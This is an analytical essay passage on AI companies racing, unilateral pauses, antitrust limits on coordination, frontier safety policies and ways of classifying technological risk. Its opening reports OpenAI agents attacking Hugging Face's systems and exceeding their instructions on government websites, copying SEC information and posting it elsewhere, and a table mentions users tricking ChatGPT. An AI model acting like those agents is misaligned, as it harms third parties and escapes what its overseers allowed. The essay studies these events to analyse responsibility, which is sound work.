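OpenAI's recent behaviour tests whether a leading company can slow down alone. In July 2026, its AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by improving its security and pausing for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, of its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The security work caused "great cost and delays". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that new monitoring also used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checked, and that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for it.

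A second pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes incidents in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites. In one, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists safeguards such as isolating models during research and closely monitoring those used inside the company.

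So a company in an intense race could stop some of its most important work for two weeks, and then pause again within three months. This is good evidence that competition leaves some choice, but much weaker evidence that a company could pause for longer. It might survive many two-week delays but lose its customers and best engineers during a two-year delay.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI sacrificed for others. Both pauses followed incidents that embarrassed it, and better security protects the company as well as outsiders. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position may lose less than usual by postponing training.

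During OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down because its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had less reason to pause if that was true. Otherwise, OpenAI was in the position of a careful A with a fast B. But OpenAI's pause would have been useless only if Anthropic, instead of merely carrying on, had taken on as much extra risk as OpenAI had given up. Nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that it did.

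According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since said that its later pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a company which holds back alone can lose ground. This is probably true, and it is a good reason for wanting rivals to slow down too. But losing ground is a sacrifice, like the 20 that A gives up, and a company that has made that sacrifice twice can't say it had no alternative.

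### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The two well-meaning developers discussed earlier would both be careful if each could rely on the other to be careful. The obvious remedy is for them to talk, but competition law may make that harder. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his call for a slowdown, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued, hoping to represent other subscribers across the country.

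As Huamani explains, the plaintiffs argue that the companies have illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, which makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

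The suit's claims have not been proven, and public support for an essay may not amount to an agreement. But even if the subscribers win, that would not mean antitrust law forced anyone to be careless. In the original two-developer race, A can save the outsiders 100 without speaking to B, so A can't use antitrust law as an excuse. The law is a more serious obstacle when A's care is useless unless B is careful too. A company in that situation can still publish what it would do if its rivals did the same, and ask for a law.

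The plaintiffs are subscribers, who may lose something if products improve more slowly. Nobody in the case represents the people who face the danger without buying anything. But the subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private, self-serving agreements between companies would also leave the public unsafe. His worry is reasonable, because companies could use a safety agreement to protect their profits, and outsiders would have no say in its terms or in when it ended.

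A law passed by a government would give them more say, at least in a democracy. Condon reports that in September President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about the dangers of AI, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. If companies sincerely ask for a binding rule and a government refuses, the companies have a better excuse for the danger that remains and the government has a worse one. On McKeown's account, the government's refusal would make the injustice avoidable.

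### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several AI companies have published policies that set thresholds for how dangerous a model can become before the company must do more to protect people from it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists nine developers with such policies. These policies are less reassuring if a company can relax them when a competitor is careless.

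OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, forbids the company to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But dig.watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The framework allows this only if OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announces the change, and keeps its own safeguards stricter than its rival's.

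With these conditions, the clause is a more careful version of "someone else will do it". A could not invoke it in the original two-developer race, where A's haste always adds to the danger, but could in the variant where the chance of disaster is 20% whether one developer hurries or both do. The difficulty is that the company itself decides which case it is in. An internal group recommends the safeguards and OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee, and all of these people know what the company would lose by delaying.

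If two companies both followed the requirement to stay stricter than the rival, they could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to be more careful than the other. But a third company with no such rule could still lead both to lower their standards almost to its own level.

The clause's threat of retaliation may keep rivals careful, but carrying it out can harm outsiders, who did nothing to provoke it, more than it harms the rival. If B is fast and A retaliates by becoming fast too, B loses 40, A gains 20, and the outsiders lose 100.

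OpenAI was still using the framework in May 2026, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but by August the company was rewriting it, so the clause may not last. OpenAI has also begun to propose opposite conditions, under which companies would be careful together. In a statement on AI policy, it says it will work with other companies on voluntary standards, including standards for when development should slow or stop, "with or without government support". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, although it also credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

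Under this proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models reached a new threshold. But OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it. The companies would also have to agree on who reviews that evidence and who can order a pause. Until they do, none of them can tell whether a rival has complied, and each can keep saying that the others would not have stopped.

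## How classifications of technological risk handle unintended harm

Many writers on AI divide its dangers into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes this as the prevailing approach. Misuse happens when people use a technology unethically, especially out of malice, as when fraudsters use faked recordings to trick victims. An accident happens when the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

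The terms "misuse" and "accident" suggest different remedies. Governments can limit misuse by restricting dangerous technology and punishing people who abuse it. Engineers can prevent accidents by building systems that are easier to understand and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Neither remedy does much about the race between developers A and B. The developers don't want to hurt anyone, and although a disaster might begin with a malfunction, better engineering would not remove their reason for hurrying.

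### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the terms "misuse" and "accident" direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The chain is often much longer, so governments may have many earlier opportunities to prevent the harm.

The first example is the railways of Europe before the First World War. According to a prominent interpretation, the timetables fitted together so tightly that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped to start and widen a war that many historians attribute largely to uncertainty and defensive decisions. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is even partly right, the trains contributed to a catastrophe while running as planned. An army that moves troops by train is preparing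 to do harm, but each government could describe its own preparations as defensive.

The other example is from early 2018, when an experimental Uber self-driving car killed someone in its path. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a straightforward accident. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

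In the Uber case, competition influenced how people used a technology, whereas in the railway case a technology changed the situation in which governments made decisions. AI might also change that situation if it helped countries find one another's hidden missiles and submarines. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might then attack first in a crisis. AI would have made that war more likely even if no AI weapons were used in it.

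Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this way of looking at risk a structural perspective. It assumes that in many situations the danger would stay much the same even if one person or organisation behaved differently. After an avalanche, for instance, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

If we use this assumption as a test, the original race between A and B is only partly structural, because A can halve the danger by being careful. Suppose instead that twenty developers each added one percentage point to the chance of disaster. One developer's care would then reduce the chance only from 20% to 19%. In the variant where the chance is 20% whether one developer hurries or both do, A's care makes no difference while B hurries, so the danger is entirely structural.

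The Uber crash is hard to classify because the result of the test depends on whether we imagine different behaviour or only different people. If this one team of engineers had left the brake switched on, the victim would probably have lived. But other engineers under the same pressure might also have switched it off, just as a new owner of Mike's fish farm might have acted as Mike did. Even if most engineers would have done the same, this doesn't excuse the ones who switched it off.

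### Disputes over "accident" and "structural"

In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) connect structure more closely with having no one to blame. They want policies that hold particular people accountable, but think these policies miss "systemic risks where no individual can be held accountable". In an example they borrow from medicine, reviewers worried about publishing a study suggesting that antibiotics relieved the symptoms of a certain disease, because doctors might then prescribe more antibiotics and bacteria might become resistant. This harm could have occurred without anyone behaving unethically.

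Schim van der Loeff and colleagues also describe the AI race as a systemic risk, but it fits their description less well. It is fairly easy to see who is hurrying in a race between a few companies, whereas nobody could trace a resistant infection to one reader of a medical journal. If nobody holds the companies accountable, that may be because no law requires it.

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the original pair of terms for almost the opposite reason, that they excuse people too easily. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) expects that if AI threatens human survival, the cause will be reckless or negligent deployment by people who ignored the harm to others. "Accident" makes such a disaster sound unforeseeable, and "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a supervillain. Krueger told one reader that "a known side-effect is not an accident".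 By that standard, a disaster in the race between A and B wouldn't be an accident, because both developers know the odds.

Some readers defended the word "accident." Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, wanted a term for an AI system that kills people against its makers' wishes, because newcomers often assume the danger comes from people who want to kill. Byrnes also pointed out that people often blame one another for accidents. President Carter's commission on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Another reader replied that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests nobody was at fault.

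This part of the dispute is mostly about what a word implies, which people evidently understand differently. Krueger and Byrnes did agree that "accident" and "misuse" together don't cover every case. For example, if two countries fought a war with AI systems and everyone died in the crossfire, the systems might have done what their makers wanted, and neither country would have to be a villain.

"Structural" can also sound too forgiving. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that it suggests no particular person or organisation was at fault, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that if people stopped talking about structure, they would tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that make them less careful.

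The 737 MAX crashes also show that people can be to blame for a harm that has structural causes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) finds common structural mechanisms behind those crashes, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the accident at Three Mile Island, and argues that AI developers face the same dynamics. "Normalization of deviance" means getting used to ignoring a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong so far. An organisation may have strong incentives to let this happen and still be at fault for not stopping it.

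Some of the confusion comes from treating structural risk as a third category alongside accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much safer people would be if those incentives changed, but not what proportion of the risk from AI is structural.

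The post also separates two kinds of danger that the term often covers. In the first, incentives make AI itself more dangerous, as in the Uber crash or when researchers build their reputations by publishing models that other people can misuse. The second is wider social effects, where AI contributes to a harm that needn't involve AI directly. For example, AI might help the biggest companies become monopolies, or make nuclear war more likely by exposing hidden missiles. The race between A and B is an example of the first kind, although a race could also have wider social effects.

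In the comments, one of the post's writers doubted that these categories were worth the trouble. Harm can result from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often results from all three, so calling it "mostly" structural is rather vague. Another comment suggests using the legal distinctions between intention, foresight, recklessness and negligence instead. Those distinctions are more useful for deciding how much to blame A, but they leave out how strongly competition pushed A to hurry, which anyone trying to prevent the next race also needs to know.

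Other writers use "structural" for risks that have more to do with complexity than with incentives. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reports that people often apply the word to risks that arise in a non-linear way, and cites Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2025) in support. Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which says that when a system is very complex and its parts depend closely on one another, minor failures can combine in unforeseen ways and cause a catastrophe, even if each part seems to be working. For example, a small delay in a highly efficient supply chain might spread until the whole chain collapses.

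The race between A and B is not structural in this sense, because each developer adds 10 percentage points to the danger and the total is easy to calculate. A monopoly could create a structural risk without any competition, by running a power grid so complicated that a small fault blacked out a country. The remedies also differ. The monopoly should probably add spare capacity or make the parts of its grid less dependent on one another, whereas A and B need a reason to slow down.

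Chin's own scheme avoids some of this trouble by describing each risk in seven ways. These include whether the harm is intentional, whether it arises from several parties' interactions, whether it develops non-linearly, and whether it reaches third parties. Someone could therefore record that a race is unintentional, involves several parties and endangers outsiders, without deciding whether to call it structural. The labels still need care, because Chin classifies the danger of chemical, biological or nuclear attacks as "internalized", meaning it mostly affects those directly involved, although most of the victims might be strangers to the attacker.

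### Sorting risks by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale risks from AI by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were acting together, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from safety engineers, who draw trees of questions to make sure they have covered every way a system could fail. Critch and Russell admit that a classification can cover everything and still be useless, for example if it sorts dangers by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. They think a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful remedies.

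Their tree has six branches. The first, "diffusion of responsibility", is for harms where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology. Its example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards. The examples for the other branches are imaginary.

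When one institution is mainly responsible, the type of risk depends on what the technology's creators expected and wanted. Sometimes the effect is bigger than they expected. For example, a social media company might generate artificial hate speech to test a filter, but the collection leaks online, where people use it to stir up hatred.

Sometimes a technology's creators want it to affect many people, but the effect is worse than they expected. In one hypothetical case, a company gives more than a billion people an email assistant that learns from which of its suggestions they send. Users send more suggestions when the assistant makes them nervous about offending someone, so it learns to make them nervous. Years later, many people have become excessively distrustful of one another.

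The fourth type is "willful indifference". For example, a company's automated experiments show that it can gain users by getting people to create problems for one another that only its products can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether users benefit, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because the system is too hard to understand.

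In the last two types, somebody uses AI as a weapon. Criminals might load explosives onto delivery drones, and states might use armed drones to kill large numbers of people in a war.

The first four types in *TASRA* all cover unintended harm, which makes it much more informative about such harm than a single category of accidents. However, a race between companies A and B fits two of these types. Neither company is mainly responsible for the danger as a whole, which suggests diffusion of responsibility. But if we consider only A's product, A knew the danger and went ahead, which looks like willful indifference.

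Both descriptions are accurate, but the tree puts each risk in only one category. Someone who concludes at the start that no single institution is responsible may never ask whether several institutions were indifferent. Companies in a race would prefer that starting conclusion. David Estlund advises checking that there really are no culprits before calling an injustice structural, and that advice is useful here too.

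Critch and Russell also tell a longer story about diffused responsibility, in which competition pushes companies to automate, much as it does in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until together they can produce everything they need. By then they have no commercial reason to protect people, and they start to use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. The change is so gradual that people fail to agree on when to stop it.

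Critch and Russell suggest regulating algorithms the way governments regulate food and drugs. They also want an institution to monitor how automated companies around the world affect one another, because individual companies might not be able to notice the pattern. People who thought only about accidents and misuse could easily overlook these remedies, so the classification meets the standard Critch and Russell set for it.

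### Counting intended and unintended harms

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland run a database that collects many such classifications. Its latest version, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including *TASRA* and Chin's paper. The researchers sorted the risks into 24 kinds of hazard and harm, which the expert survey on AI risks also used. They also recorded whether each risk came from people or AI systems, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the AI system was put into use.

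Slattery and colleagues had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks by cause. They classified 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as "other", a category for risks whose descriptions left the intention unclear or allowed for both.

These figures don't show how many of the risks involve harm that nobody aims at, because Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. By their definition, the harm that Justice Kagan's getaway driver causes is intentional, although the driver only foresees it. It is less clear how they would classify the risk when a developer knowingly accepts a 10% chance of disaster. Their examples of intentional risks, such as an AI system programmed to deceive, are closer to the ordinary meaning of "intentional".

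The most common combination, at 18% of the coded risks, was harm that people cause intentionally once an AI system is in use. Harm that AI systems cause unintentionally at the same stage was second, at 14%. These correspond closely to misuse and accidents. Unintentional harm from human decisions, which would most naturally include a race between developers, made up only about 9% across all stages. So the older division between misuse and accidents still seems to influence which risks people write about.

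These percentages don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs. Slattery and colleagues counted descriptions of risks, so a danger that appears in thirty documents may count thirty times, and an author who divides fraud into five types adds five entries. The count can also rise without any increase in danger. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine documents added in December 2025 brought in about 200 new risk categories. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its author had presented it, usually with only one coder, and did not record how likely or severe it was.

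Records of actual incidents seem a better guide to what happens. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reports about harm and near misses involving AI. Hoffmann, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, identified six ways AI leads to harm.

| Mechanism | Intentional? | Example |
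|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | Apps create fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | Yes | Forum users make a voice program imitate celebrities saying hateful things |
| Attack on an AI system | Yes | Users trick ChatGPT into explaining how to commit crimes |
| AI failure | No | An Arkansas program miscalculates how much home care disabled people need |
| Failure of human oversight | No | Staff accept a program's accusations of cheating in English tests, and Britain cancels thousands of visas |
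| Integration harm | No | Scheduling software gives Starbucks workers unpredictable hours |

Integration harm is easy to miss if one looks only for accidents and misuse. The Starbucks software matched the number of workers to the number of customers, as intended, but it made it hard for workers to plan their lives or rely on their pay. Similarly, after Chicago's police installed a gunfire detection system, they had to respond to about 70 of its alerts a day, and then took longer to reach people who had called for help.

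The failure of oversight in the English tests also had more than one cause. The program flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have made the staff doubt it, but they still classified more than half of those tests as invalid. Hoffmann suspects they trusted the machine too much. In other cases, people have reasons to follow a program even when they doubt it. Some American doctors rely heavily on software that predicts opioid abuse because they fear losing their licences if they appear to prescribe too much.

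Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms by applying them to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures played a part in 89 of them. In 48, it was impossible to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or designed one to do harm. Most incidents in the sample involved unintentional mechanisms, and some involved several mechanisms.

The AI Incident Database also publishes an automatic classification that uses the MIT repository's definitions. It labels 560 incidents unintentional (57%), 416 intentional (42%) and 12 other (1%). The "other" share is surprisingly small, given how hard Hoffmann found it to establish what people intended.

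Hoffmann describes intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of obvious dangers between the two ends, and counts unclear cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The unintentional group may therefore include harm caused by companies that knew what might happen, so the classification does not show that most harm from AI is innocent.

The database also depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories. Suppose 100 intentional and 300 unintentional harms occur in a year, and journalists report half of the intentional harms and a tenth of the unintentional ones. The database would then contain 50 intentional harms and 30 unintentional ones, so intentional harms would make up 63% of the entries but only 25% of the harms that occurred. Hoffmann thinks misuse probably gets more attention than integration harm, but nobody knows by how much.

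The entries also vary widely in how much harm they cover. One might describe a single car crash, while another concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Hoffmann estimates that COMPAS probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions in two years. Gradual harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, may never appear as incidents.

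Competition is especially hard to find in such records. Hoffmann's method follows events from the time someone puts an AI system into use, so it may miss a company's earlier decision to skip a test because a rival was ahead. Journalists may not know about that decision either. Someone classifying the Uber crash from the first commentary would probably have called it an AI failure, because they wouldn't have known that engineers had switched off the brake.

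Many dangerous races will also leave no record, because if no disaster follows, there may be no incident to report.

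## How to find what a risk framework leaves out

As Critch and Russell admit, a set of categories can cover every possible case and still be useless. This often happens because one category holds everything left over. Suppose a hospital sorts its patients into those with broken bones and those without. Every patient fits into exactly one group, but the second group includes people with cancer, burns or labour pains. A doctor who knows only that a patient is in the second group doesn't know what to do next.

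The same can happen with a risk framework, a set of categories and questions that people use to decide which dangers count and what to do about them. If "accident" means any harm that isn't misuse, the two categories cover everything, but we learn very little by calling a harm an accident. "Unintended harm" has the same weakness. A medicine's side effects, a traffic jam and a disaster in a race between two companies are all unintended, but they call for quite different responses.

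A leftover category does no damage as long as people remember that putting a danger in it does not deal with the danger. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) classifies the weaknesses that could help to bring about human extinction. Some of these, such as our constant need for food and air, come from being alive. The paper suggests leaving them in a leftover category so that people can concentrate on weaknesses that laws and institutions can change.

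A framework's blind spots are the kinds of harm, victim, cause or remedy that its questions don't prompt its users to consider. Even a logically complete framework can have many.

### Why nobody can simply list the omissions

*Risk and Culture* (Adams, 2016) describes a common dispute between highway engineers and people who live beside busy roads. The residents complain that their road is dangerous, and the engineers show them a map with few or no accidents on it. But the record may be good because parents forbid their children to cross, old people are afraid to, and everyone else crosses quickly. Families who live opposite each other often remain strangers. The map can be accurate and still omit most of the harm, and the engineers would not discover this by checking it again.

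The residents noticed the harm because they had a different idea of what a dangerous road does to people. The circularity problem is that to list what one framework leaves out, we need another framework, which will have omissions of its own. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, argues that institutions see only what their usual ways of talking and working let them see, even when they are trying to learn from a disaster. In 1984 a chemical factory in Bhopal, India, built to an American design, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. Afterwards, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and how it told people about risks, but it developed no new way to assess the danger of moving a technology to a country with a very different industrial culture.

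People who use a framework can still discover what it leaves out, because it can fail by its own standards. If the engineers built a footbridge over the "safe" road and hundreds of people began to use it every day, they would have reason to doubt their map. Complaints can also help, because the people who make them seldom know or care which categories the experts use.

Comparing two frameworks may give a rough idea of how many harms both leave out. Suppose one team lists 40 harms from a new technology, another team with a different framework lists 30, and 20 harms appear on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30 harms, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the harms, the total is 60. The teams have listed 50 between them, so about 10 are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how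 many marked ones appear in a second catch.

The estimate depends on the teams working independently. If they have read the same books, their lists will overlap more, and the estimated number of missing harms will be too low. Experts on a new technology have usually read the same books, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they have thought of everything.

### Five questions to ask

Published criticism of risk research suggests five questions that anyone can put to a framework, including one they like.

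**What must be true of a harm before it counts?** This question comes mainly from *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), which criticises the study of existential risk, the field concerned with human extinction and similar catastrophes. The field's best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which he measured partly by technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would then count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. But a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might not count if the survivors recovered.

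Cremer and Kemp would also rather ask how much each danger adds to the overall chance of extinction, and by what routes. They think it is a mistake to ask whether each one could kill everyone, because that question favours dangers for which people can tell a complete story ending in extinction. They thought it favoured AI over climate change, which might do most of its damage by making other disasters worse. The general point still holds, though AI looks much less speculative now than it did in 2021, when they published the first version of their paper.

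Jasanoff gives the more ordinary example of chemical testing. Scientists have become very good at measuring how toxic a chemical is, but their methods assume that people encounter one chemical at a time. Two chemicals that are harmless separately but poisonous together can both pass every test.

**Whose losses count?** For almost any project meant to change society, Jasanoff would ask who will be hurt and who will benefit. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Challenges to Evaluating Emerging Technologies and the Need for a Justice-Led Approach*, shows how careful review can miss people who are left out of the research. Before researchers in the United States test a drug on volunteers, a review board checks that the risks are reasonable and that the volunteers have agreed to them. A hundred trials might each pass review and treat their volunteers well, yet include no children. Doctors would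 then have to guess how to treat children, although no researcher had done anything wrong and no board had made a mistake. London calls this a portfolio-level problem because it appears only when the trials are looked at together.

Averages can also hide losses. Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, complains that writers on catastrophic risk describe climate change as the sum of everyone's small choices. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest 10% of people were responsible for 52% of carbon emissions, and the poorest half for 7%. The average person in the richest tenth therefore emitted about 37 times as much as the average person in the poorest half. Poorer countries also tend to be more vulnerable to the damage. It is true that everyone contributes, but that description leaves out these differences in responsibility and vulnerability, which governments have argued about in climate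 negotiations for thirty years.

**How far back do people look for causes?** Liu and colleagues think extinction research has focused too much on hazards, external events that might kill us, such as an asteroid or a pandemic. They write risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. An earthquake is a hazard, but it is a risk only if buildings in the earthquake zone (exposure) would collapse (vulnerability). If the formula is roughly right, halving the number of weak buildings reduces risk as much as halving the number of earthquakes, and is much easier.

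Liu and colleagues also distinguish vulnerabilities by cause. Some exist because nobody acted, some because people created them through carelessness, and some because somebody maintains them on purpose. The world has no defence against asteroids because nobody has built one. Farmers in many countries grow the same few crops, partly because competition rewards it, so one new plant disease could do enormous damage. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a power station's software may keep it secret in the hope of using it against an enemy.

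The search for earlier causes could go on forever, since competition between farmers has causes too. It is sensible to stop when finding an earlier cause would no longer change what anyone should do.

**Which remedies does the framework leave out?** Cremer and Kemp think many writers on existential risk recommend building safer versions of a powerful technology and rarely consider a ban, because they assume nobody can stop it. There are precedents for stopping. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against the military use of such methods seems to have curtailed further research. This is a reason to consider a ban, though one might not work for a technology with more obvious military and commercial value.

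Remedies can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues worry that governments will be drawn to a simple technical fix, such as paying for more vaccine factories, and then feel free to ignore the slower work of repairing their institutions. Other remedies hurt people whom the framework left out. Jones reports that hydroelectric dams, which reduce emissions, have forced poor communities from their homes, and that turning food crops into fuel has raised the price of food.

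**Who chose the categories?** Adams took his title from a 1982 book by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They start from the fact that nobody can know or guard against every danger, so every society has to select some to worry about. Ian Hacking, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, retells their example of a people in Zaire who suffered from fevers, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for special concern. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that groups select dangers that help to hold them together. A small environmental group, for example, cannot compel its members to stay, but it can keep them by teaching that they are pure and the world outside is polluted, so it is likely to choose pollution.

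Cremer and Kemp ask the same question about existential risk. Most of the field's researchers work in or near Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and much of their money has come from a few very rich people. Other people may not be consulted at all. Adams describes people he calls fatalists, who expect to have no influence over events and so take no part in arguments about them. In 2002 he and a colleague predicted that fatalists would have a negligible effect on British debates about workplace safety, and a decade later he thought they had been right.

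None of this shows that the chosen dangers are unreal, as Hacking argues in reply to Douglas and Wildavsky. They describe the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda who believe that their cows will suffer if someone drinks milk too soon after eating vegetables. This doesn't harm the cows, but most of the pollution that environmental groups complain about does make people ill. Hacking also mentions a gas terminal on an island in the Thames, where a government report put the chance of an accident killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand each year. That risk is enough to explain the neighbours' fear without a sociological theory. He adds that small, alarmed groups may be useful because they make everyone notice new dangers.

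A framework's origin is therefore a reason to check it, but not a good reason to reject it. Inviting more people to choose the categories does not always help. Jasanoff supports public participation but warns that it often comes too late to change anything, and that people may have to put their objections in the language of risk assessment to be heard. For example, residents who object that a road has divided their neighbourhood may find that only accidents are up for discussion.

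### When it is reasonable to leave something out

Defenders of a narrow framework can argue that leaving out some harms is not a fault, just as a smoke alarm isn't faulty because it doesn't detect burglars. Accident maps help engineers decide where to put traffic lights, and the engineers may never have claimed that the maps measured anything else. Jasanoff would reply that technical skill tends to make an analysis look complete as well as accurate. People who think the analysis is complete may then overlook the harms it leaves out.

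Trying to list every danger can also make a safety agency more likely to miss a serious one. Suppose one has 1,000 hours a year for investigating new dangers. It can spend 50 hours on each of 20 dangers but only two on each of 500, so with the longer list it will probably overlook any danger that takes 30 hours to understand.

Some of the critics accept this. Cremer and Kemp want a plausibility threshold so that researchers don't spend time on fictional disasters, and they concede that any way of categorising risks will be partly arbitrary. So they object only to where others have drawn the line and how openly they drew it.

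London also limits what counts as an injustice. Losing a job to new technology, as people in the ice trade did to refrigerators, is a real harm, but London does not think it makes the technology wrong. An innovation raises a question of justice when it threatens people's real freedom to form, pursue and revise a plan for their lives, or when it repeats an old pattern of exclusion. A cancer drug that works on only one kind of tumour creates an inequality between patients, but banning it would make some of them worse off and nobody better off. It would raise a question of justice if, year after year, the drugs that reached the market were all for the diseases of one favoured group.

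This line is hard to draw in practice, because a 60-year-old worker who loses the only trade they know may have little freedom to revise anything. But if every disappointment counted as an injustice under a framework, a government could not use it to decide which ones to deal with first.

### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotic resistance is a good case for comparing frameworks because it kills many people and hardly anyone intends it. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria, but any resistant ones survive, multiply and may spread to other people. Each use therefore makes the drug slightly less likely to work for someone else.

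The GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that antimicrobial resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. These people would have lived if their infections had responded to the drugs. Another 3.57 million people died with resistant infections that might have killed them anyway, for a total of 4.71 million. The team expected deaths caused by resistance to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050.

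These deaths are unevenly spread across regions and age groups. In an earlier *Lancet* study, published in 2022, Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated that resistance killed 27.3 people per 100,000 in western sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 and 6.5 per 100,000 in Australasia. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

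Someone who thinks in terms of accidents and misuse will notice patients who demand antibiotics for a cold, which the drugs can't cure, and hospital staff who don't wash their hands. These are real problems with fairly cheap remedies. But antibiotic resistance also develops when doctors prescribe the right drug in the right dose to someone who needs it, so ending all misuse would only slow it down.

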